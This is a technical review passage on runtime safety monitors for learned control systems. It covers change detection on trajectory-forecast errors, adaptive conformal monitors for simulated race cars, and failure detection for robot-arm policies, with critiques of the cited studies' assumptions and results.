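On an open highway most cars keep their lane and speed, so they are easy to predict. At a junction a car may turn, wait or drive straight on, and a forecast that picks the wrong option can be off by many metres even if the training data contain thousands of similar junctions. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) also says that accurate forecasts are hard at intersections and roundabouts.

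In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) examined the errors of two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA, on three collections of recorded traffic. The errors always formed a low group and a high group. The high group's share ranged from 5.9 per cent of errors (GRIP++ on American highways) to 42.3 per cent (FQA on city streets in the ApolloScape data). In the drive they plotted, the number of vehicles and their speeds hardly changed when the error switched groups, so they inferred the current group from the errors themselves.

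### One error, two meanings

A made-up example shows why the level matters. Suppose errors in easy scenes follow a normal distribution with mean 1 m and standard deviation 0.5 m, and errors in hard scenes have mean 3 m and standard deviation 1 m. The detector should find a shift that adds 1 m to every error. Its score is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an error is with and without the shift:

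ln[f(e − 1)/f(e)] = (e − μ − 0.5)/σ²

This score equals 4(e − 1.5) in easy scenes and e − 3.5 in hard ones. A CUSUM adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9. An error of 2.5 m adds 4 in an easy scene, so two such errors in a row trigger the alarm. In a hard scene the same error scores −1, and the total stays at zero.

The next table shows the effect of giving the detector the wrong reference. The single-average row uses a mean of 1.5 m and a variance of 1.19 m², the values that result if three quarters of all errors come from easy scenes.

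| Reference | Score of an ordinary 3 m error in a hard scene | Score of a shifted 2 m error in an easy scene |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scenes only | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| Hard scenes only | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| One average for both | +0.84 | 0 |
| The level that applies | −0.5 | +2.0 |

With the single average, nine ordinary errors in a hard scene cause a false alarm, while the typical shifted error in an easy scene adds nothing. Raising the threshold would delay both the false alarm and the detection of real shifts. With the correct level, four errors of 2 m trigger the alarm, and ordinary hard traffic does not.

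### A hidden Markov model of the error

In practice the detector does not know whether the error level, Z_t, is low or high. A hidden Markov model describes how the level might change using transition probabilities, which give the chance of each level at the next step based only on the present level. Each level has its own emission distribution, from which the model draws the error.

Suppose the level in the example stays the same with probability 0.95. After a long easy stretch, the normal model gives an error of 2.5 m a probability density of

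0.95 × 0.009 + 0.05 × 0.352 = 0.026

where the second term allows for a switch to the hard level. With the 1 m shift, the density is 0.95 × 0.484 + 0.05 × 0.130 = 0.466. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore ln(0.466/0.026), or about 2.9. After a long hard stretch, the same error scores about −0.8.

If the error stays at 2.5 m after the easy stretch, the second 2.5 m error adds only 0.7 and later ones add about 0.3 each, because a switch to the hard level becomes a better explanation for the errors. The alarm takes 13 steps instead of two. Uncertainty about the level makes the detector much slower when a shift makes easy scenes look like ordinary hard ones.

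Guo and Su's 2025 detector, Mode-Aware CUSUM, avoids this calculation. It picks the level that best explains the current error, weighted by how common each level is, and keeps a separate total and threshold for each level. In the example, it would assign every error above about 2.1 m to the hard level. An error of 2.5 m would then score −1 even after a long easy stretch, so the higher errors caused by a shift could partly mask it.

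The detector still outperformed a CUSUM with a single reference distribution. In simulations where the level followed a Markov chain, its delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for the CUSUM. When the level never changed, the delays were much closer, at 11.8 steps for the detector and 12.3 for the CUSUM.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians call the underlying problem quickest change detection. A shift begins at an unknown step ν, and the detector raises its alarm at step T. Two quantities measure its performance:

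- The mean time to false alarm (MTFA) is the average of T if no shift ever occurs.
- The worst-case average delay (WADD) is the average of T − ν + 1, with alarms before ν counting as zero, for the least favourable starting step ν and the least favourable errors before it.

The designer chooses γ and minimises the worst-case average detection delay (WADD) subject to a mean time to false alarm (MTFA) of at least γ. For a CUSUM, the delay is longest when the preceding errors leave the running total at zero as the shift begins.

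Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the classical solution to forecast errors. If the errors are independent, with known density f before the shift and g afterwards, a CUSUM of ln(g/f) is optimal. A threshold of b = ln γ satisfies the false-alarm limit, and for large γ the delay is about

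ln γ / KL(g ‖ f)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example it is 2 for easy scenes and 0.5 for hard ones. The threshold of 6.9 corresponds to γ = 1,000 steps, so the formula gives a delay of about 3.5 steps in easy scenes and 14 in hard ones. At ten steps a second, this allows a false alarm every 100 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour raises the delays only to about 5 and 21 steps, because they grow with the logarithm of γ.

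Designers seldom know g, so Guo and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the errors rise by a fixed amount κ. If the errors are normally distributed and actually rise by η, the average score after the shift is κ(η − κ/2)/σ², which is positive only if κ is less than 2η. In their test with η = 2.5, the detector worked with κ = 1 and failed with κ = 5 and κ = 10. A designer should therefore assume the smallest shift worth detecting.

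### Comparing pairs of errors

The 2026 detector adapts a method from *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) that checks whether recent errors follow one another in the usual way. It works without g, an estimate of the current level, or a likelihood ratio.

The detector first divides the errors into blocks of m = 50, or about five seconds at ten errors a second. It turns each block into 49 overlapping pairs (e_{t−1}, e_t), which show how the error changes from one step to the next, as single errors cannot. For example, two sequences can both have high errors half the time, but one that switches level at every step has far more pairs with one low and one high error than one that switches every 20 steps.

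The detector then compares the block's pairs with pairs from ordinary driving by computing the maximum mean discrepancy D:

D² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

X and X′ are random pairs from the block, and Y and Y′ are random pairs from the reference data. The kernel k measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the third is the average similarity between them. If the two sets have the same distribution, D is zero.

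Finally, the detector subtracts an offset ζ from D, adds the result to a CUSUM, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds b. Because k cannot exceed 1, a single very large error has a limited effect.

This detector compares each block of errors with the long-run mixture of both levels, whereas the rule in the example judges each error by the level that applies. On a highway where only 6 per cent of errors are high, five seconds of ordinary merging could fill a block with high errors and produce a large D. Longer blocks would contain a more typical mixture but take longer to collect.

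### What the guarantee requires

For suitable constants, the proven bounds are

MTFA ≥ m·e^(qb) and WADD ≤ mb/(√d − √a)² + m√d/(√d − √a)

Here q is a positive constant, a bounds the random variation of D, and d is the distance between ordinary and shifted pairs, minus ζ. As in the classical solution, raising the threshold increases the time between false alarms exponentially but the delay only linearly.

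The proof assumes that the errors follow a hidden Markov model both before and after the shift. Each model's probabilities must stay constant, and every switch between levels must be possible. The two models' long-run distributions of pairs must differ by more than ζ, but the designer doesn't need to know the shifted one.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful in traffic. The model treats errors within a level as independent, but forecasts made one step apart share L − 1 future positions, so their errors will usually be similar. It also treats the switching probabilities as fixed, but they change when a car leaves a highway for a city. The published estimates of these probabilities are also unclear. The 2026 paper's table defines p as the probability of staying at the same level and lists values of 0.15 to 0.32 on highways and 0.50 to 0.91 in cities. These values imply more frequent switching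 on highways, but the text describes switches as rare on highways and frequent in cities.

The published settings also don't meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires the offset ζ to exceed a, the bound on ordinary variation, which is at least √(2/49), or 0.20, when m = 50. Guo and Su used ζ = 0.05. To bring a below 0.05, a block would need more than 800 errors, or 80 seconds of driving. The bound is pessimistic, since the measured average of D on ordinary blocks was 0.05. But an offset equal to that average gives the total no downward drift, so the time to a false alarm grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. A slightly larger offset would restore the drift.

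### Results on recorded traffic

Guo and Su tested the detector on NGSIM (highways), nuScenes (mixed traffic in Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing), with GRIP++ and FQA as forecasters. To create shifts, they altered the recorded paths of vehicles by up to 1 m while keeping speed, acceleration and jerk within three standard deviations of the training average. The alterations averaged 0.5 m and raised the mean forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 m.

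The table gives results for GRIP++. Each dataset column shows the AUROC, then the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of shifted cases. The delays come from a separate test with normally distributed errors.

| Detector | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture score, no accumulation | 0.74 / 57% | 0.69 / 65% | 0.62 / 73% | 47.6 |
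| CUSUM, one distribution | 0.82 / 44% | 0.76 / 52% | 0.69 / 61% | 41.4 |
| CUSUM, Gaussian mixture | 0.85 / 41% | 0.79 / 48% | 0.73 / 56% | 36.2 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.88 / 36% | 0.82 / 43% | 0.77 / 51% | 26.9 |
| New detector | 0.93 / 24% | 0.89 / 31% | 0.84 / 39% | 17.5 |

The new detector did best throughout, although its false positive rates were still high. When the errors had heavier tails, its delay rose by 17 to 18 per cent, compared with 38 to 52 per cent for the single-distribution CUSUM.

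The new detector's advantage disappeared in another test, which included the CUSUM that assumes a fixed rise in the error. That simpler detector took 16.4 steps, and the new one took 16.7. The altered paths raise the forecast error, which is the change the simpler detector assumes. A shift that changed only how often the error switches level would test the pairs better.

The delays are also hard to reconcile with the method. A detector that checks only at the end of each 50-step block would reach its first check about 25 steps after a shift on average, and at most 50. The paper mentions sliding-window updates, which would allow earlier alarms, but the proof covers separate blocks.

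The false-alarm rate behind the delay column is also uncertain, because the paper gives the MTFA as "≈ 2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the 2025 paper, or a number of blocks, it means 100 steps, or about ten seconds between false alarms.

Guo and Su's results also do not show how well the detector distinguishes a shift from an ordinary hard scene, because their tables separate the datasets but not the easy and hard stretches within them. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrates the risk of pooling easy and hard driving. The driving command alone predicted a planner's heading failures with an AUROC of 0.795, because the failures were common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within strongly curved trajectories, every monitor was close to chance.

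### No feedback from the alarm

The traffic tests used recordings rather than a closed loop, so the other vehicles followed the same paths whatever the forecaster predicted. On the road, a car that wrongly expects a neighbour to cut in may brake, which makes the driver behind brake and changes the next forecasts. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls the loss of this interaction a "dynamics gap" and finds a significant disparity between forecasters' accuracy on fixed datasets and their performance when they help control a car.

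The forecaster's error levels may therefore differ between recordings and closed-loop driving, so the reference data should come from closed-loop runs. The tests also don't show whether an alarm leaves enough time to act. Guo and Su leave connecting the alarms to a fallback controller for future work.

The time available is shorter than the delays suggest, because a forecast's full error is known only after its L steps have passed. Guo and colleagues used 25 steps for highway traffic. At ten steps a second, that adds 2.5 seconds to the 17.5-step delay of 1.75 seconds. A car at 90 km/h travels about 106 metres in those 4.25 seconds. Checking the first predicted positions without waiting for the rest would shorten the wait, but early positions are usually easier to predict and may reveal less.

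## Race cars: predicting a safety violation instead of novelty

In the taxiing aircraft, a classifier learned in advance which images lead the aircraft off the runway. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues instead predict failures by forecasting where the machine will be over the next few steps and checking the forecast against a safety rule. They argue, as Sinha and colleagues did in 2022, that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, and support this with an experiment.

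### A pole that stays up in unfamiliar conditions

The experiment uses the cart-pole, a standard control task. A cart on a track carries a hinged pole, and at every step the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. A run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The controller is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

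Lin and colleagues varied gravity, pole length and pole mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps at each setting. They estimated the likelihood of each trajectory from its similarity to trajectories recorded under the training settings. At many settings the likelihood dropped sharply while the controller kept the pole up. Changes in pole mass did little harm on average, but stronger gravity and certain pole lengths caused failures.

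The drop is sharp partly because of how likelihood is measured. A 20-step trajectory consists of 80 numbers, four per step, and the estimate places a narrow bell curve around each training trajectory. If every number moves away from the nearest training trajectory by half that curve's standard deviation, the log-likelihood falls by about 80 × 0.5²/2 = 10, so the likelihood falls by a factor of about 22,000. The study plots these values but sets no alarm threshold, so it gives no false alarm rate.

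The runs were also very short. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation gives a standard episode of 500 steps, and the simulator code from Google (2020) sets each step at 0.02 seconds. If Lin and colleagues kept that default, their 20-step runs lasted 0.4 seconds. Under the standard physics and starting positions, a pole on an unpushed cart takes almost half a second to lean 12 degrees. Steady pushing in one direction would bring it down in about nine steps, so the test catches gross errors, but it doesn't show that the controller could balance the pole for long.

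Other controllers performed worse under novel conditions. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), 11 of 16 trained controllers earned low to mediocre rewards with the cart on a much longer, shifted platform. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that controllers playing the video game Pong from images failed in almost all altered versions. Novelty may therefore be a better warning sign for a controller that uses a camera than for one that receives four exact measurements.

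### Scoring a trajectory against a safety rule

Lin and colleagues write the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that measurements must meet over time. A rule can require a condition to hold throughout a period, at some point during it, or until another condition is met. The robustness value ρ measures how well a trajectory satisfies the rule, and is negative if the trajectory violates the rule and positive if it satisfies it.

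For the cart-pole, the rule is that the pole angle θ and cart position x always stay within their limits for 20 steps:

ρ = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|)

"And" becomes the smaller of the two values, and "always" becomes the smallest value over time. ("Eventually" would become the largest.) The table shows the calculation for four steps of a made-up trajectory.

| Step | Angle θ | Position x | 12 − \|θ\| | 2.4 − \|x\| | Smaller value |
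|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.50 |

The robustness value of these four steps is 0.5, because the pole comes within half a degree of its limit. If it leaned 13 degrees at the next step, the value would fall to −1.

The example also shows a weakness of this formula, which compares degrees with units of distance. With the cart at the centre, the pole can lean 9.6 degrees before the angle affects the value. The average robustness in the cart-pole study can therefore be high even when the pole is already leaning badly. Dividing each margin by its limit would fix this.

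### From a forecast to an alarm

During operation, the monitor takes the last five states of the system, predicts the next five with a neural network, and computes the robustness ρ̂ of the forecast. Five steps later it can compute the true value ρ and record the error

R = ρ̂ − ρ

which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. From the recorded errors it derives a margin C, and it raises an alarm when ρ̂ < C. If the four steps in the table were a forecast and C were 0.8, the true robustness could be as low as 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the alarm would sound.

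Ordinary conformal prediction would set C so that about 90 per cent of calibration errors lie below it, but its guarantee does not cover consecutive states or shifted data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the margin during operation. If δ is the target error rate, the margin at step t is the value that a share 1 − δ_t of past errors do not exceed, and δ_t changes according to

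δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the learning rate. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error above the margin lowers δ_t by 0.045, which widens the margin. An error within the margin raises δ_t by 0.005. The two effects balance when one error in ten exceeds the margin.

If δ_t falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite and the alarm sounds whatever the forecast. No error can exceed an infinite margin, so δ_t never falls below −γ. By the same reasoning, it never rises above 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes in δ_t over T steps then gives

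|average of e_t − δ| ≤ (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

where δ₁ is the starting level. With δ₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent of errors exceed the margin.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, however unfamiliar. But *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the same method to learned models of an environment, notes that designers must let δ_t leave the range from 0 to 1. A monitor that always keeps its margin finite therefore loses the guarantee.

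### An average doesn't protect the dangerous moment

The bound limits how often forecasts are too optimistic over a whole run, but they could be too optimistic much more often just before a collision. If a car drives safely for 950 steps and heads towards a wall for 50, its forecasts could exceed the margin at all 50 dangerous steps and the run could still meet a 10 per cent target.

The adjustment is also too slow to help in an emergency. Lin and colleagues set γ to 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès chose for daily stock-market data covering many years. At that rate, five errors in a row lower δ_t only from 0.1 to 0.0775, which moves the margin from the 90th to about the 92nd percentile of past errors. The monitor also has to wait five steps to check each forecast, so it may not detect the first dangerous error until the car hits the wall.

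With γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.905 after 200, the maximum length of a run in one of the race-car experiments. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a tighter limit for overly optimistic forecasts, which are the dangerous errors. Their share exceeds δ by at most (δ₁ + γ)/(Tγ), or 21/T with these settings, so after 200 steps it is at most 20.5 per cent. The limit allows an error at every one of the first 23 steps, so it guarantees nothing for a car that crashes that early.

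The proof also doesn't cover the race-car monitor's forecasts. Dixit and colleagues prove the result for forecasts one step ahead, where the true value is available before the next forecast. For longer forecasts, they say only that the margin from delayed errors is a good measure. The race-car monitor forecasts five steps ahead, so the margin it has just checked is for a forecast made five steps earlier, not for the current forecast, which determines whether it raises an alarm.

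Later work addresses the weakness of a long-run average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter stretches of time without requiring the size of the shift in advance. However, even a short stretch may contain more safe steps than dangerous ones.

### Retraining the forecaster

Widening the margin makes the monitor more cautious without improving its forecasts. If a shift makes the forecasts much worse, the margin may become so wide that the alarm sounds constantly. Lin and colleagues therefore add incremental learning, which trains the system on new data while keeping what it has already learned.

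The monitor saves the stretches of driving for which its robustness forecast was badly wrong. Engineers later group these stretches into clusters of similar trajectories and train an additional forecaster for each selected cluster. During driving, the monitor uses the forecaster whose cluster best matches the latest states. Keeping the original forecaster matters because, in one test, retraining it improved its predictions in corners but made them worse on straight sections.

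This helps only from the second encounter onwards, because the engineers first need data from the new conditions. In the experiments, the researchers trained and tested the additional forecasters on the same kinds of shift.

### Two race-car experiments

The first experiment simulates an F1Tenth car, a small model race car, in a square course of hallways 1.5 metres wide. A neural network steers the car using 21 lidar distance measurements. Lin and colleagues recorded 407 normal runs and 200 runs with each of four faults: three missing measurements, five missing measurements, random noise of up to 0.9, and random noise of up to 1.0. The safety rule requires the car to stay more than 0.3 metres from every wall.

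The second experiment uses a larger simulated car on a two-lane race track. Its controller trained with one other car on the track, and the shifted conditions have up to two, three, four or five. The safety rule requires the car to stay more than 5.4 metres from every other car. Each lane is five metres wide, so passing a car in the next lane would normally break the rule even without a collision. The results therefore measure how well the monitor predicts close passes and crashes.

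The researchers compared their monitor with four simpler versions:

- a plain forecast without a margin
- a fixed conformal margin
- a robust conformal margin, taken from Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*
- the adaptive margin without retraining.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the new distribution lies within a known distance ε of the old one. If that distance is total variation, their method raises the percentile used for the margin by ε, apart from a small correction. With ε = 0.08, the value used for the F1Tenth car, the margin for a 90 per cent target comes from about the 98th percentile of calibration errors.

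Each cell in the table gives recall, precision and timeliness, in that order. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicts, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and timeliness is the average number of steps between alarm and violation, with a maximum of five.

| Method | F1Tenth, normal | F1Tenth, five measurements missing | F1Tenth, strongest noise | Track, five other cars |
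|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.40 / 0.93 / 2.75 | 0.48 / 1.00 / 2.91 | 0.79 / 0.97 / 4.02 | 0.82 / 0.71 / 4.16 |
| Fixed margin | 0.66 / 0.68 / 3.30 | 0.56 / 0.85 / 3.13 | 0.90 / 0.79 / 4.49 | 0.90 / 0.67 / 4.52 |
| Robust margin | 0.50 / 0.72 / 4.17 | 0.45 / 0.87 / 2.83 | 0.63 / 0.87 / 3.61 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 4.08 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.90 / 0.56 / 4.50 | 0.56 / 0.92 / 3.11 | 0.96 / 0.61 / 4.80 | 0.97 / 0.54 / 4.88 |
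| Adaptive margin and retraining | – | 0.94 / 0.76 / 4.75 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 4.89 | 0.98 / 0.59 / 4.93 |

The full monitor had the highest recall and the earliest alarms in all three shifted conditions. With noisy lidar, retraining restored precision to the level of the fixed margin, while recall stayed higher. On the crowded track, about two in five alarms were still false.

With five measurements missing, the average error rate was a poor guide to how well the system predicted violations. The fixed margin covered 88 per cent of forecast errors, close to the target of 90, so the adaptive margin had almost nothing to correct. Yet both margins missed 44 per cent of the violations, probably because the forecaster did well on long straight sections and badly at the corners, where cars hit the walls. Only retraining raised the recall, so a car that met this fault for the first time would have received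 little protection.

The comparison with Zhao and colleagues' robust method is hard to interpret. The robust margin should never be smaller than the fixed one, because both use the same calibration data and the robust margin takes a higher percentile. But Lin and colleagues report that on normal F1Tenth runs the robust margin covered only 41 per cent of errors, while the fixed margin covered 92 per cent. A shift in the data cannot explain this, since both margins were tested on the same runs. An implementation problem is possible, and the poor results in the table should not count as evidence against the robust method.

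The objection to the method's assumption is stronger. The estimated distance between calibration and test errors ranged from 0.142 on normal F1Tenth runs to 0.454 with five other cars, but a 90 per cent target requires ε to be below 0.1. Some of the 0.142 may be sampling error, because the calibration set contained only one window from each of about 60 runs. A designer would still struggle to show that a real shift stays below 0.1.

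None of the compared methods is an OOD detector. Lee and Lin, two members of the team, state in their 2025 poster *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that monitoring safety directly is less conservative than detecting a shift. The cart-pole study makes this plausible, but the race-car experiments don't test it. A test would require running an OOD detector on the lidar measurements from the same drives and counting its false alarms.

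### What the monitor has to know

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the system's state, the map and the position of every obstacle without error. They do this to separate safety monitoring from state estimation and object detection, but the assumption also rules out the failures that Cai and Koutsoukos, among others, built OOD detectors to catch.

In the F1Tenth experiment, the missing lidar measurements affect only the controller, while the monitor still receives the car's exact position and the location of every wall. A real car that had this information could also use it to steer. If the monitor had to rely on the faulty lidar, the missing measurements that distort the controller's input could also distort the monitor's robustness values.

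The adaptive margin would not necessarily correct such an error. Suppose rain makes the emergency braking system overestimate every distance by nine metres, and the rule is to stay at least one metre behind the stopped car. The true distance is four metres, and the car will cover all four within the forecast period, so the true robustness is 0 − 1 = −1. The monitor, however, starts from 13 metres and calculates 9 − 1 = 8. When it later checks this forecast, it uses distances that are also nine metres too long and again gets 8. The recorded error is zero, so the margin does not widen.

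A frozen camera could even narrow the margin. The forecaster predicts that the obstacle will get closer, but the measured distance stays the same, so its forecasts appear too pessimistic. The guarantee on the average error still holds in both cases, but it applies to the measured robustness instead of the real one.

A safety monitor could use radar or other sensors that keep working when the camera fails, as the fallback-safe controller does. It can also learn to work from raw data. *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmed, Roza and Mata, 2025) uses sequences of sensor and control data to forecast how far a car will deviate from its lane, and estimates the forecast's uncertainty. This approach does not need an exact state, but the forecasting network has to interpret unfamiliar sensor data itself.

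Supporters of OOD detection can reply that a detector doesn't have to treat every novelty as an emergency. *WATCH* (Prinster et al., 2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when changes are harmful or too extreme for it to adapt to. A novelty detector can also respond more than five steps before a violation.

The two kinds of monitor could also work together. An OOD detector could check whether the position data are trustworthy, and a safety monitor could determine whether the car needs to brake. If the images were unfamiliar, the safety monitor would switch to radar or widen its margin, and the car would no longer have to stop for a harmless novelty.

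## Robot arms run by learned policies: thresholds that change during a task

Lin and colleagues could check their race cars against a distance rule because the monitor had exact position data. A robot folding a towel sees it only through cameras, and it is hard to write a formula for "folded" or to list every way the task can fail. Researchers therefore monitor robot arms with scores learned from recorded runs.

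Many of these arms follow a policy, a single neural network that maps camera images and joint positions directly to movements. Engineers usually train it by imitation learning, and it produces no separate position estimate that a monitor could check. Normal scores also vary between phases of a task. A normal grasp, which involves contact and a partly hidden object, may score higher than a failure in another phase. Failures are often slow and have no clear moment of failure. For example, an arm may freeze or keep missing an object until its time runs out.

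### Comparing each plan with the one before

Many recent policies plan several actions at a time. In the simulated and real tasks in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the policy proposes the next 16 actions. The robot carries out the first four or eight and the policy then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap by 12 or eight actions. A policy should mostly keep to its plan in familiar conditions, but may switch back and forth between different plans when it is failing.

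The monitor, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), draws 32 or 256 plans at each planning step because these policies are random by design. In the same situation, a policy may pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next, so comparing two single plans would be misleading. STAC measures the distance between the old and new batches, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy that Guo and Su used for forecast errors. It adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a constant threshold, the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs.

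The sum only grows, so a successful run causes a false alarm exactly when its final total exceeds the threshold. Calibration therefore uses one number per run, and correlation between images does not invalidate it. By the same ranking argument as for p-values, the false-alarm limit covers the whole episode if new successful runs resemble the calibration runs. A 5 per cent limit needs at least 19 calibration runs. Agia and colleagues had ten in their real-robot test, so even a threshold at the highest total guarantees a limit of only 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

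STAC did well when policies failed erratically. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, it caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successful runs. A detector that measured how unfamiliar the images were flagged every successful run with a box of unfamiliar size, although the novelty was harmless. A simpler score, based on how well the policy could reconstruct its own actions, was 95 per cent accurate, against 96 per cent for STAC. With unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised its alarm after an average of 14.7 seconds.

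A policy can be consistent but wrong, though. It may keep proposing the same plan while the arm is stalled, or confidently put an object in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC caught only 44 per cent. (Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that agreed because they shared a mistake.) Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It receives a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and predicts whether the robot will finish. The combination caught 93 per cent of these failures and increased the false positive rate by 7 per cent. GPT-4o, one of the models used, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled arm but too slow for one about to hit something.

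On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Combined with the vision-language model, it caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average. The researchers judged each alarm by how the run ended, so the tests don't show whether stopping the robot would have helped.

### Scores learned from successful runs

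In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat failure detection as OOD detection over time. Their method, FAIL-Detect, needs data only from successful runs. It computes a score at each planning step and compares the score with a threshold that changes during the task.

They tried several scores, and the best overall, named logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations into random noise. During training, the researchers mix an observation O (image features and robot state) with a noise vector Z to get O + s(Z − O), where s lies between 0 and 1. The network f learns to predict the difference Z − O from the mixture. At run time it receives the pure observation, with s = 0, and the score is

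‖O + f(O, 0)‖²

Xu and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how unlikely the resulting noise is. But an observation with no noise mixed in contains no information about the noise vector Z. If Z is independent of the observation O, the network's best prediction is the average of Z − O, which is −O, so a familiar observation should score close to zero. The score may therefore work more like an autoencoder's reconstruction error than like a likelihood.

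It takes about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 plans. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

### Building the band

The threshold is the upper edge of a conformal band, which the researchers calculate from successful runs in four steps:

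1. They divide the runs into groups A and B.
2. From group A, they compute the mean score μ_t at each time step t and a typical deviation s_t. One version of s_t is the largest deviation from the mean at that step, leaving out extreme runs.
3. For each run in group B, they find its largest relative excess, D = max over t of (score_t − μ_t)/s_t.
4. They take h, the 95th percentile of these values if the target false-alarm rate α is 5 per cent, and set the threshold at μ_t + h·s_t.

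(The published formula for D subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure dips instead of rises. An upper threshold needs the order shown here.)

Suppose a task has three time steps, one each for reaching, grasping and lifting, and group A gives the means and deviations in the table below. One run in group B scores 1.0, 5.2 and 1.6, so its relative excesses are 0, 0.2 and 2.0, and D = 2.0. The other three runs in group B have D values of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. If h is set to the highest of the four values, 2.0, a new successful run has at most a one in five chance of a false alarm.

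| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score in group A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Typical deviation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Band threshold | 1.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| New normal run | 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Run in which the object slips during the lift | 1.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Normal run that starts its grasp one step late | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

A constant threshold of 3 catches the slip, which scores 3.5 during the lift, but also flags the normal grasp, which scores 5.8. Raising the threshold to 6 lets the grasp pass but misses the slip. The band, which changes during the task, accepts the normal run and flags the slip, because 3.5 is ordinary for a grasp but far too high for a lift.

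### What the band guarantees

If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the chance that its score ever crosses the band is at most α, apart from a small-sample correction. Like STAC's limit, this limit applies to the whole episode, because each run in group B contributes only its largest excess.

The limit does not cover missed failures. As with per-input detectors, false alarms can also outnumber real failures when failures are rare. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, moving a can between bins, the policy failed in 2 per cent of runs. At α = 5 per cent, about 70 per cent of the flagged runs could be false alarms, even if the detector caught every failure.

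The guarantee also depends on timing, as the last row of the table shows. The late grasp is normal, but its score of 5.2 comes when the band is set for a lift, so it triggers a false alarm. A slip at step 2 can also go undetected, because the band there allows scores up to 7. If the calibration runs vary in speed, the guarantee still holds, but the average at each time step mixes different phases, and the band becomes wider and less sensitive.

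Both problems are realistic. The simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg took an average of 151 steps, with a standard deviation of 20. When the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run, the average rose to 195 steps. As with the car in traffic, the monitor would need another way to identify the phase, and it might have to do so from unfamiliar images.

### Tests of FAIL-Detect

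Xu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, with 1,000 ordinary runs of each and 2,000 test runs for the moving-camera condition. For a slower type of policy, they used 125 and 250. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. Both figures are averages across settings, using whichever score did best in each. A designer has to choose one score in advance, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower.

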